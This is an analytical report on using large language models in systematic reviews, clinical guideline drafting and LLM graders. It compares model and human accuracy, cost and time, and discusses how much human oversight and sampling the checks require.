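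A review screen being developed for AgentSLR shows the paper beside a form the model has already filled in, with the supporting passages highlighted. The reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects each entry. The experts said that false entries were usually easy to spot and that the drafts saved them effort overall. However, seeing the model's answer first exposes reviewers to automation bias, and checking existing entries gives them little reason to look for missing ones. The pipeline produced less than half of the expected parameter records, so most of the missing records would still be missing after a reviewer had checked every entry.

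### Hours, dollars and where to spend them

Model fees were small compared with the cost of the labor they might replace. They ranged from $13.9 per pathogen for gpt-oss-120b to $1,348 for GPT-5.2, yet the two models had almost the same average F1 across all stages (0.70 and 0.69). Kimi K2.5 had the highest average, 0.74, and cost $277. These fees appear to exclude text conversion, because the team estimates that a complete run with gpt-oss-120b costs about $50, which is roughly the $13.9 model fee plus $36.6 for text conversion.

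A run took 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human work. That is about 19 times faster, but only if nobody checks the output. The team also reports a 58-fold saving, which compares a computer running around the clock with people working eight-hour days.

The human figure combines average article counts from four PERG reviews with one research associate's time estimates. Screening 9,132 abstracts at 45 seconds each takes 114 hours. Reading 1,102 full texts at four minutes each takes 73 hours, and extracting data from 395 papers at half an hour each takes 198 hours.

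The human-first design therefore adds back about 114 hours, or between 76 and 152 if an abstract takes 30 to 60 seconds. If those times are for one reviewer, the total would double to about 228 hours, because PERG uses two. The model takes over full-text screening, which saves a single reviewer 73 hours, so people keep the larger of the two screening jobs.

Direct reading would free the hours spent screening abstracts, but at the estimated rates it would wrongly include about 700 of the 9,132 papers, compared with about 175 in the human-first design. A person could read the 525 extra papers in about 35 hours, less than a third of the time one reviewer needs to screen the abstracts. The additional text conversion would cost $267.

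Neither design recovers the relevant papers that the model rejects after reading them in full, about 55 in a review of this size. Rejections are easier to recheck in the human-first design, because the model would reject only about 590 papers and one person could reread them all in about 39 hours. With direct reading, the model would reject more than 8,000 papers, so a team could realistically check only a sample. A team that must not miss studies could have two people screen abstracts and then recheck every full-text rejection, which would take about 270 hours of screening work in total. A team that needs a usable answer within days of an outbreak would do better with direct reading and a human check of the papers the model includes, which would take about 70 hours.

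## Systematic reviews of treatments: a model replaces one of two reviewers

To guard against human error in reviews of treatments, two people screen the same records without seeing each other's decisions, then copy the same data into separate forms and compare the results. They discuss any disagreements, and a third person decides if they cannot agree. According to *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study protocol, Cochrane has two people select the studies, requires two independent extractions of outcome data, and considers them highly desirable for other data. Teams with less time may have one person extract the data and another verify it.

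A second person makes a clear difference in screening. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which one trained person screening abstracts found 87% of the relevant studies and two people together found 97%. If the two missed studies independently, they would be expected to find 98%, so people overlook only a few of the same studies.

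A second human screener takes many hours to find each study that the first missed. The 23 Cochrane reviews that Sanghera and colleagues used had an average of about 5,200 records and 12 relevant studies. People screen at most about two abstracts a minute, so a second screener would spend at least 43 hours on an average review and find about one more relevant study. That study could be the largest trial in the review or a small one that doesn't change the review's conclusions.

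Paired extraction is slow too. Cinar and colleagues report that pairs of human reviewers took from February to December 2024 to extract data from 536 papers, even with software that flagged their disagreements. Lau (2019) estimated in *Systematic review automation thematic series* that one large review for a US health agency, with five questions and about 10,000 citations, could cost more than $300,000.

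### The model extracts and a person verifies

Gerald Gartlehner, who led the trial of single-reviewer screening, has also tested a model as the first extractor. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compares two processes run side by side in six ongoing reviews, one done entirely by people and one in which a version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced each value judged the results, which covered 9,341 data elements from 63 studies.

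| Measure | Model plus human verifier | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (reported data correctly extracted) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (extracted data that are correct) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Elements with any error | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Elements with a major error | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The two-point gain in accuracy amounts to about 190 of the 9,341 data elements. For major errors, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (2.2–2.8% and 2.4–3.1%), so the study found no clear difference in the errors most likely to mislead. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because their widths match a calculation that treats all elements as independent, although errors often cluster within a paper.

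Both processes left nearly four major errors per study. Missing data were the most common error in both, while the values entered in the table were almost always correct. As with AgentSLR's review screen, checking the completed entries does little to reveal the missing ones.

The tables from the two processes matched on only 77.2% of elements. A team that kept both tables and resolved the differences could have caught most of the errors in either one, because two people, or a person and a model, rarely make exactly the same mistake. But this would have required the full human process as well as the model. Having a person verify a single table takes less work because there is no second table to produce and compare.

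Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though Gartlehner and colleagues had difficulty tracking time consistently. If 41 minutes was typical, the total saving was about 43 hours, or seven hours per review. That is less than 1% of Lin and Yeh's 1,100 person-hours for a traditional review, but the share would be larger for a review with hundreds of studies.

New tools can also slow reviewers down at first. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief writes that the tools Cochrane is evaluating need long training periods for both the AI and its users, and that so far each review has taken longer than it would have by hand. The 41 minutes concern only extraction, so this doesn't contradict them, but a team should not expect to save time on its first review.

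### What newer models change

The extraction study used Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all several generations old. A newer model would probably make fewer errors in the first draft of the table. The effect on the final table is less certain, because a verifier who rarely finds an error may stop looking closely.

The June 2026 protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* plans a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model released in February 2026. In one team, one person will extract data from 100 trials in children and another will verify it. In the other team, the model will extract the data and a person will verify it. An adjudicator will check only the elements where the teams disagree, so if both make the same error, it will count as correct. The researchers will also repeat some extractions after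 a week and a month to see whether the answers change, and will test whether the model can find its own errors. The study has no results yet.

Tests of newer models on related tasks are not very encouraging. *ReviewPilot*, tested with three such models in October 2026, reached an extraction F1 of at most 0.788 on five fields from the epidemic reviews used to test AgentSLR. Errors in the reference data may have lowered this score, but it doesn't support dropping the verifier.

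In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) tested eight new models on screening and concluded that they were not ready to replace people. The more expensive new models brought very little improvement. Software engineering reviews may have vaguer inclusion criteria than reviews of drug trials, so medical reviewers could see better results.

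### A person and a model both vote

Screening can keep two independent votes with only one person. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a person and a model each screen every record, and a person settles any disagreements. Alternatively, the model can screen first and a person can review its work.

Sanghera and colleagues call a combination of voters an ensemble and compare two voting rules. In a parallel ensemble, one vote to include is enough to keep a record. In a series ensemble, both voters must choose to include it. If the voters miss relevant studies independently, at rates m₁ and m₂, then:

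recall in parallel = 1 − m₁ × m₂

recall in series = (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)

A person who misses 13% of relevant studies and a model that misses 10% would together find 98.7% of them in parallel, but only 78.3% in series. The series rule saves more work because the person doesn't have to read anything the model has rejected, but this also means nobody can catch a study that the model wrongly excludes.

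The team ran several models on 119,695 records from the 23 Cochrane reviews, which contained 271 relevant studies. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates. All the models are now old, but the effect of combining them is still informative.

| Screener | Relevant studies found (of 271) | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 245 | about 6,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 223 | about 2,100 |
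| Both, in parallel | 254 | about 6,500 |
| Both, in series | 214 | about 1,700 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lean heavily toward inclusion | 271 | about 69,400 |

GPT-4o missed 26 studies and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed 48. Both missed 17 of the same studies, more than three times the roughly five expected if their misses were independent (26 × 48 / 271). A pair of people misses 3% of studies, less than twice the 1.7% expected if their misses were independent. The figures come from different datasets, but they suggest that two models' misses overlap more than two people's do.

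This would be a good reason to pair a model with a person if a person and a model overlap less than two models do, but the study can't show whether that is so. The team tested combinations of people and models only on a smaller set of 800 records, where six combinations found every relevant study. The most precise of the six paired a researcher with the inclusion-leaning GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 found all the relevant studies on its own with the same precision, so the researcher added nothing measurable. People and models also tended to do worse on the same reviews, though the association was weak.

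The workload depends mainly on how many irrelevant records the model keeps. For a review with 10,000 records, replacing the second screener saves about 83 hours. In that role, GPT-4o would keep about 510 irrelevant records. A person could recheck those abstracts in about four hours, or read the full papers in 34 hours at the four minutes each that Padarha and colleagues allow. The inclusion-leaning GPT-3.5 would keep about 5,800 irrelevant records, which would take 48 hours to recheck as abstracts. Reading them in full would take nearly 390 hours, so a model with perfect recall can create more work than the second screener would have done.

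When the person who rejected a study also rechecks its abstract and makes the final decision, the model's vote to include the study helps only if that person changes their mind. Teams could avoid this by sending disagreements straight to full-text reading or to someone else.

The savings vary a lot between reviews. Cruz and colleagues cite a test of 18 models on three reviews, in which the models cut one reviewer's workload by 33–93%. The reduction depended strongly on how the inclusion criteria were worded. A team would have to test the model on some of its own records before relying on either figure.

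### otto-SR: removing both people

otto-SR is a system that screens, extracts data and judges risk of bias without a person at each step. Christian Cao of the University of Toronto leads the project, and the latest version of the team's preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, describes four tests. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, the system uses GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, so newer models might do better.

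The screening test covered 32,357 citations from five reviews. otto-SR found 96.7% of the studies that the original authors had included after reading the full texts, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Both rejected about 98% of irrelevant citations. In the extraction test, on 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR was right 93.1% of the time and the researchers were right 79.7% of the time. The risk-of-bias test measured otto-SR's agreement with a reference standard, without a comparison group of researchers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR scored 0.98 for randomized trials but 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests.

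The screening comparison depends on how good the human group was. Cao, presenting the work under the same title at ISPOR's May 2026 conference, said the comparison was with "traditional dual human workflows". But the human group's 81.7% is lower than the 87% that Sanghera and colleagues cite for a single trained person, and much lower than the 97% for two. Against a pair that found 97%, otto-SR would have no advantage. Those benchmark figures cover only abstract screening, so a pair might do somewhat worse over the whole screening process.

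Sanghera and colleagues, who published before otto-SR appeared, explain why such comparisons are difficult. The original authors know what kinds of study they meant to include, while outsiders have only the written criteria. The original authors' decisions also define the right answers, an advantage PERG's reviewers share. In Sanghera and colleagues' test, three researchers who rescreened other people's reviews found only 72–78% of the relevant studies. The otto-SR result therefore shows that the system can outperform outsiders who work from written criteria, but not the team that designed the review.

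The last test repeated and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. otto-SR wrongly excluded very few studies, with a median of zero per review. It found 114 eligible studies, versus 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may simply be newer than those reviews. In the new analyses, a result became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one.

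Two human reviewers examined every discrepancy in this test, and the new analyses used otto-SR's output only after this check. The three changed results therefore do not show what would have happened without a human checkpoint. The check would also be hard to repeat in a new review, because the team found discrepancies by comparing otto-SR's output with an existing Cochrane review. A new review has nothing to compare with unless people do some of the work themselves.

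Cao reports that otto-SR redid the 12 reviews in two days. The conference abstract equates this to 12 work-years and calls it "superhuman performance". The abstract of the latest preprint omits all three claims. Bann, Lowther and colleagues (2026), in *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?*, point out that the 12 work-years are based on one year per review. But a review that takes a year rarely occupies one person full time. At Lin and Yeh's figure of 1,100 person-hours per review, 12 reviews would take about seven work-years. The two days also seem to cover the system's run but not the human checks that followed.

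Independent testing would help, but as of 2026 the team had not released the tool publicly. The librarian who wrote the UBC Wiki page had no access to the tool in July 2025 and could not assess it.

### What the joint statement means by human oversight

Four organizations that set standards for reviews published a joint position on AI in autumn 2025: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The statement (Flemyng et al., 2025) supports RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations that first appeared in September 2024.

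The statement lets authors use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigor or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the whole review and must report any AI that makes or suggests judgments, including decisions on eligibility, extracted data and risk of bias. They should name the tool and its version, justify its use with evidence and give its limitations.

The statement says that "AI and automation in evidence synthesis should be used with human oversight", but it doesn't specify how many people must check the output or whether they must check all of it. Much of the oversight it describes takes place before the work starts, when authors weigh the risk of errors and decide whether to test the tool on their own review. The statement also says that authors should describe any steps they took to verify the output, "wherever possible and practical".

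The statement does suggest one specific use for a model, as the second reviewer in rapid reviews, where a single person often screens the abstracts. The model would add a check that many rapid reviews don't have, whereas in a full Cochrane review it would replace an existing one.

In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, objects that the guidance "tells people what to do, without telling them how to do it." Flemyng told the magazine that authors need to validate a tool in their specific review before using it, because there isn't enough evidence for "a blanket roll-out".

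The 2026 revisions address some of this criticism. In April 2026, Thomas and Hair presented the updated guidance, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, to a US National Academies committee that is revising standards for systematic reviews. A "responsible handover framework" now helps authors decide whether to use a tool, use it with extra safeguards or reject it. The reporting template has a new line for authors to state the degree of human oversight, for example how they reviewed or overrode the tool's output.

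Thomas and Hair also distinguish validation, which means showing that a tool performs well enough in a particular review, from verification, which means that a person checks the output itself. They ask for validation when AI screens, extracts data or assesses quality, and for verification when generative AI helps frame the question, translate search queries or draft text.

This distinction could greatly affect how much checking people do. A team might show on a sample of papers that a model extracts data reliably, then let it process the rest without a person checking each value. That would require less checking than in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, where a person verified all the model's extractions. But it is hard to reconcile with Thomas and Hair's own view that AI should be "a companion, not a replacement". They acknowledge that reviewers have not agreed on how accurate a tool needs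 to be, so two teams could validate the same tool and reach opposite decisions.

### Whether better models make oversight unnecessary

If a model did outperform a careful human pair, there would be little reason to keep both people screening. The second person is there to find what the first one missed, and a model could do that in minutes. Even now, 43 hours of a researcher's time seems like too much for about one extra study if a model would have found the same study. Those hours might be better spent improving the search, since screeners can't find a study that the search missed.

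Removing the last human reviewer is harder to justify. *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis* (2026), an editorial in JBI's journal, argues that full automation should not be the aim. One of its reasons is that developers build LLMs to predict text rather than to find and appraise evidence. This is a weak argument, because tests can measure how well a model screens studies, whatever its original purpose. The editorial also points out that reviews affect people's lives. That is a reason to use whichever method makes the fewest serious errors, which could be a model.

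A model's high average performance can hide a failure in a particular review. In Sanghera and colleagues' test, the models' performance varied between reviews. If many teams use the same model, they may all miss the same kind of study, while separate human teams would be more likely to make different errors. A person who checks a sample of exclusions in each review could notice such a failure before it affects the review's conclusions and the clinical guidelines based on them.

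Commercial interests are another concern. Cochrane's editor-in-chief notes in Nature that private companies developed most of the available tools and that few models are open source. Reviewers can't inspect a closed-source tool to see whether it favors trials with good results for one company's drug. They could still test for this bias by comparing the tool's decisions with those of people who have no stake in the drug.

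### Cochrane's own comparison

Cochrane is now testing how much human work its reviews need. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (Gartlehner) describes a study of 10–15 review updates that compares people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The researchers can drop a tool that performs badly and add another without restarting the study. They will also run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see how much the results change.

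Cochrane chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. otto-SR made the shortlist of nine. RTI International, a research institute where Gartlehner also works, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024, though Gartlehner reports no personal ties to either company. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* reports that a Cochrane journal invited an article from Nested Knowledge's developers and then retracted it over conflicts of interest. Cochrane expected the study's results in the latter part of 2026.

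The study sets numerical limits that the joint statement lacks. The researchers will stop testing a tool for screening if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For extraction, the corresponding limits are 90% and 98%. A tool can also fail by exceeding a 3% limit on major errors, which is based on the 2025 extraction study.

People would often fail these tests. All three researchers in Sanghera and colleagues' study had a screening sensitivity below 80%. In the 2025 extraction study, sensitivity was 86.5% for people alone and 89.4% for the model with a human verifier, both below the 90% limit if Cochrane's study measures sensitivity in the same way. The sensitivity limits come from a survey of what users expect of AI tools, and users seem to expect more than human reviewers achieve. If the researchers apply these limits strictly, they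 could reject a tool that makes fewer errors than the people it would replace.

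## Clinical guidelines: checking only the weakest and weightiest steps

A clinical guideline is advice for doctors on how to treat or screen for a condition. The evidence often comes from systematic reviews, which report only what studies found, so a panel of experts has to decide what to recommend. LLMs can now draft these recommendations too. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) proposes that people check such drafts only where the model is weakest or an error would do the most harm.

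### How a panel reaches a recommendation

Many panels follow GRADE, a method for rating evidence and turning it into recommendations. Each panel names the outcomes that are critical to the decision, such as death or stroke, and rates how certain the evidence is for each outcome. The overall rating is normally the lowest of these ratings.

The panel makes value judgments at this first step. GRADE's handbook gives the example of clearing bacteria from the digestive tract of intensive care patients on ventilators. Good trials show fewer infections and probably fewer deaths, but the evidence on whether the treatment breeds resistant bacteria is poor. The overall certainty from these same studies is low if the panel considers resistance critical and high if it considers resistance important but not critical.

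The panel then weighs benefits against harms and decides how strong its advice should be. A strong recommendation implies that nearly all patients would want the treatment, and a weak or conditional one implies that many would not. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) says that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is moderate or high. A reviewer can check whether a draft follows that rule. But deciding how many bleeds are acceptable to prevent one stroke is a value judgment that can't be made from an accuracy score.

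Two panels can therefore read much the same evidence and advise differently. AuntMinnie's *Updated Canadian breast cancer guidelines recommend biennial screening* reports that in May 2024 a Canadian task force proposed against systematic breast cancer screening for women aged 40 to 49, leaving the decision to each woman and her doctor. Its US counterpart recommends screening every two years from age 40. According to MDedge's *New Canadian BC guidelines emphasize personal choice*, the Canadians relied on the evidence the US panel had found but added a review of what women value, which the US panel had not examined. Values may not explain the whole difference, since the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's earlier set of answers, *Breast Cancer Update (2023)*, also cites different populations and health systems.

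A model that drafts recommendations also makes such judgments. In *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*, Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) gave 52 papers on hernias beside a stoma, a surgical opening in the abdomen, to GPT-5.1 and asked it to answer the nine questions in a 2017 European guideline. The model had also received the guideline, so the answers that matched it prove little. On four questions where the panel had made no specific recommendation, the model gave advice anyway, such as to watch and wait when a hernia causes few or no symptoms.

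Śmietański and colleagues concede that the model arguably overstepped, but it is hard to call that an error. GRADE's handbook encourages panels to make weak recommendations even when the evidence is poor, because doctors and patients still have to make a decision. The model's strong recommendation against a type of collagen mesh is easier to fault. It was based on hernias often returning in a single long-term series of patients, which would normally support only a conditional recommendation.

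### Quicker and its weak points

*Streamlining evidence based clinical recommendations with large language models* (D. Li et al., 2025) presents Quicker, an LLM system that drafts clinical recommendations. Zhang and Fu summarize its design and tests. Quicker breaks a clinical question into parts, searches PubMed in several rounds, screens the records and reads the full texts. It then judges each trial's risk of bias, compiles a GRADE table of effects and certainty, and drafts the recommendation.

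In a test of Quicker with a single reviewer, on questions with randomized trials, each recommendation took 20–40 minutes. The developers also tested the separate steps on about 26,200 records from three guideline projects. Screening should exclude 99.49% of these records, leaving about 134. On one project's dataset, the basic version of Quicker's screening had a sensitivity of about 0.79, so it missed roughly one relevant study in five.

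Numerical extraction had a precision of only about 72%. If a recommendation rests on five extracted numbers and errors are independent, all five will be right about 19% of the time (0.72 to the fifth power). Quicker also missed selective reporting, in which a trial's authors publish only some of the results they planned to report, and had trouble assessing bias from missing data. It once misclassified a small randomized trial as an observational study, which can lower the certainty rating because GRADE traditionally starts observational evidence at low certainty.

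Quicker mostly used GPT-4o, now an old model, and extraction has probably improved since. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* that OpenAI's o4-mini-high, with web access, extracted facts from 80 landmark cancer studies with 99.2% accuracy. These were famous studies, and the facts included easy ones such as the first author and the journal. When the same model drafted a whole guideline update, it got only 16 of 26 trial results right and cited 12 studies that do not exist. A checklist based on Quicker's weak points in 2025 may therefore direct reviewers to the wrong step in a newer system.

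Quicker's risk-of-bias ratings agreed poorly with those of guideline panels, but this is hard to interpret because people also disagree with one another. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Trained reviewers typically reach a κ of only 0.15–0.20 with RoB 2, the Cochrane checklist that Quicker uses, according to *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026). For example, two people who agree on 50% of trials and would agree on 40% by chance have a κ of 0.10 / 0.60, or 0.17. The same study compared four models from 2025 with published human ratings and found κ values of 0.06–0.13. A reviewer who overrules the model may therefore be replacing one debatable rating with another. Agreeing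 on the criteria first probably helps. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two experienced reviewers who had done so gave the same rating in 149 of 161 cases, though they used Cochrane's older and simpler checklist.

### The proposed short check

Zhang and Fu want each draft to come with an evidence bundle: the included studies, a table of their results with links to the supporting passages, and a map from each statement to its evidence. It should also state which databases and dates the search covered. A person would then make four checks. Their proposal is more specific than the joint position statement on AI in reviews, which calls for human oversight but doesn't specify what to check. The last column of the table lists gaps that Zhang and Fu do not discuss in these terms.

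| What a person checks | Weakness it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility of a sample of borderline studies | Missed or wrongly included studies | Relevant studies that the model rejected with confidence |
| Primary outcomes and key effect estimates of high-impact trials | Wrong numbers | Errors in smaller trials and other outcomes |
| Risk-of-bias judgments, especially on selective reporting and missing data | Poor agreement with panels | Wrong judgments that the reviewer accepts |
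| Consistency of each recommendation with its evidence | Advice that goes beyond the studies | Errors in the evidence table itself |

The most worrying gap is in the second check, where a reviewer who checks only primary outcomes could easily skip the harms, because trials usually choose a benefit as their primary outcome. In the intensive care example, the evidence on resistant bacteria could determine the certainty of the whole recommendation. The team could close this gap by checking every outcome that the panel has called critical.

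The fourth check cannot settle the value judgments. Zhang and Fu leave these to a human panel, which the system should supply with information on benefits, harms, patients' values, cost and fairness. A reviewer can still check whether the wording fits the evidence. Knauer and colleagues found that models overstated evidence when drafting an update to a German lymphoma guideline. The models treated modest effects as practice-changing and presented drugs approved in the US or Japan as standard treatment in Germany.

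Zhang and Fu also suggest stopping the pipeline when any stage scores below a set minimum, and referring cases to a person when the model's output is uncertain. They warn that a model's stated confidence is often unreliable, so they would test it against past panel decisions or look for disagreement between repeated runs. Too many referrals could delay sound advice.

They had no access to Quicker, tested none of this, and call their safeguards hypotheses. Other evidence on guidelines is also limited. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development*, a review of work on continuously updated guidelines, found only three studies that used AI or automation in any part of the process.

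### What a sample leaves in place

Suppose a draft contains 200 items that someone could check, such as extracted numbers and eligibility decisions, and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer checks 20 at random. The chance that none of the ten wrong items is in the sample is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

If a draft has ten errors, the reviewer's sample will contain none of them about one time in three. On average the sample contains one error, so nine stay in the draft even if the reviewer corrects everything in the sample. A clean sample is also weak evidence of a low error rate. If 26 of the 200 items (13%) were wrong, the sample would still be clean about one time in 20.

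The reviewer would have to check 51 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten errors. Checking that many would still correct only two or three errors on average, unless the team checked all the remaining items whenever the reviewer found an error. With a sample of 20, this rule would lead to a full check 66% of the time.

Choosing items by risk can catch many more errors than choosing them at random. Suppose eight of the ten errors are in 40 numbers that feed directly into the recommendations. Checking all 40 could remove eight errors, while a random sample of 40 would contain two on average. Because the targeted check provides little information about the other 160 items, the team would still need to check a small random sample of them to find out whether it had chosen the right 40.

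These figures apply only if a reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether reviewers do this for risk-of-bias judgments. Two clinicians each checked all 161 judgments from a small, specially trained model called TRoB-1. The model made 42 errors in the first clinician's set and 43 in the second's; the counts differ because the clinicians chose different passages for it to read. The clinicians changed no correct judgment to a wrong one, but they corrected only 13 and 18 errors, respectively, leaving more than half the errors in each set.

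The first clinician spent about 20 seconds on each check, after choosing the passages. Both clinicians saw the model's explanation before deciding, which may have made its answer more persuasive. If reviewers caught errors at these rates in the sampling example, they would find no errors in a sample of 20 roughly 70% of the time, instead of 34%. Numbers are probably easier to check than judgments about bias, so the true figure would depend on the mix of items.

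### How much of the speed remains

Zhang and Fu reject full re-checking because it "would negate the speed advantage". They expect the remaining gain to be real but smaller than the 20–40 minute run time would suggest, and they give no figure. Their comparison is also uneven, because the run time is for one recommendation, while the months they compare it with are for a process that includes work Quicker does not do.

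The TRoB-1 study gives some idea of how long the third check would take. People working without the model needed 40–45 minutes per trial to judge risk of bias. The first clinician needed about 16 minutes, 14 of them to find the relevant passages. At that rate, checking a recommendation based on ten trials would take about two hours and 40 minutes, at least four times as long as Quicker's run. An evidence bundle with links to the passages could cut this to about 22 minutes, but then the reviewer would rely on the model to have found the right passages. TRoB-1 leaves selective reporting entirely to people, since judging it requires comparing the published paper with the trial's protocol, and this would take additional time.

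Even so, a much fuller check than Zhang and Fu propose may be practical. The three guideline projects in Quicker's test had an average of about 8,700 records each, about 45 of which should have remained after screening. At two abstracts a minute, one person would need about 73 hours to screen all the records again. At the half hour per paper that Padarha and colleagues allow, extracting the data from the 45 studies again would take about 22 hours, and checking their risk of bias would take another 12. Re-checking only a sample makes sense for the thousands of excluded records, but the case against full re-checking is much weaker for the included studies, because their numbers go straight into the recommendation.

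A working week of checking is short compared with the usual timetable for a guideline. Knauer and colleagues report that the German lymphoma update ran from February 2024 to October 2025 and contained 30 substantive changes. One person spending a full day checking the evidence for each change would need about six weeks. Faster drafting doesn't shorten the time the panel needs to deliberate.

Knauer and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that experts write the recommendations and models look for mistakes. They had two models audit 28 recently updated cancer guidelines, for less than $0.50 each. One error the models found, in a formula for a leukemia risk score, could have led to a high-risk patient being classed as low-risk. People needed 10–15 minutes per guideline to verify what the models had flagged. Nobody searched the guidelines independently for other errors, so the share that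 the models missed is unknown.

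## Public health and drug label questions: a model grades the answers

In the cancer guideline audit, models looked for errors in text that people had written. Developers of question-answering tools now use models to check other models' answers in much the same way, because people can't read them all. A model used this way is often called an "LLM-as-a-judge". It is far cheaper than an expert, which makes it a tempting substitute for a human checkpoint.

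According to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), a grader receives the question, the answer and either a reference answer or a scoring guide, and returns a structured assessment. If the tool answers from documents, the grader may also receive the source passage. Suppose the official guidance is to keep a child with chickenpox at home for at least five days and until all the blisters have crusted over, and a tool answers "five days or until the blisters have crusted over, with plenty of fluids". The grader should fail the answer for adding advice on fluids that isn't in the passage and for replacing "and" with "or". The second error is easier to overlook and could lead parents to send an infectious child back to school.

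### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test a grader by having people score the same answers. The share of matching scores can mislead when nearly all answers pass. Suppose a person and a grader each pass 90 of 100 answers:

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 82 | 8 |
| Grader fails | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 answers. But if both had passed 90% of the answers at random, they would still have agreed on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, used above for risk-of-bias ratings, corrects for this:

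κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the person and the grader had each passed 50 answers, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. The low kappa here reflects a real weakness in the grader, which caught only two of the ten answers that the person failed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a less extreme case, where 80% agreement gave a kappa of 0.59.

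### Public health guidance

In *Healthier LLMs*, Feldman, Harris and colleagues (July 2026) tested a grader on answers about UK government public health guidance. Their benchmark has 7,929 multiple-choice questions drawn from 687 documents. When models could retrieve the guidance, several got about 99% right, compared with 88% for people who did a cursory web search. The team also gave the models 760 of the questions without answer options, which is closer to how the public would use such a tool.

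Software can't mark free-form answers against a key. Eleven models each answered 760 questions, producing 8,360 answers. At two minutes per answer, one person would need about 280 hours to read them. The team graded them with gpt-oss-120b, which also screened papers for AgentSLR. The grader received the question, the answer, a reference answer, the passage behind the question and instructions for four criteria. Two expert reviewers independently scored 100 of the answers. The last three columns of the table give the kappas.

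| Criterion | What the answer must do | Two reviewers | Grader and reviewer 1 | Grader and reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Add nothing that is absent from the guidance | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | Include every key point the question needs | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | Convey the guidance accurately | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | Make the main point clearly | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

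On faithfulness, the grader agreed with each reviewer at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. Even so, if about half of the answers pass, kappas of 0.64 and 0.71 mean the grader and a reviewer disagree on 15 to 18 answers in 100. On completeness, the team considers the grader within the range of human disagreement, but both of its kappas are well below the reviewers' 0.76. The 95% intervals overlap, so a larger sample would be needed to tell whether the grader agrees with the reviewers less than they agree with each other.

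The chickenpox error is a failure of factual consistency, and both of the grader's kappa intervals for that criterion include zero. At a kappa of zero, a grader marks inaccurate answers as failing no more often than accurate ones. The criterion seems hard to apply, since the reviewers' own kappa was 0.46, but they agreed with each other far more than with the grader.

These results support using a grader alone to compare which of two systems adds less material or leaves out fewer key points, as long as its mistakes affect both systems about equally. They do not support using a grader alone to judge whether a particular answer is accurate enough to give to the public. Feldman and colleagues similarly base most of their analysis on faithfulness and completeness and treat the factual consistency scores as only indicative.

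An answer can fail the faithfulness check and still be correct. Only 64% of the best model's answers passed, but the models could draw on up to 15 retrieved passages and the grader was given just one, so it failed correct advice that came from the others. Sending every failure to a human reviewer would mean checking more than a third of the best model's answers, many of them harmless, and inaccurate answers could still get through.

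A better search would reduce this work. Faithfulness fell sharply when the passage the question was based on appeared lower in the search results. The best method combined keyword and vector search, and it ranked the right passage first for 80% of questions.

All the questions came from the guidance, so this study can't show what a tool does when the documents contain no answer.

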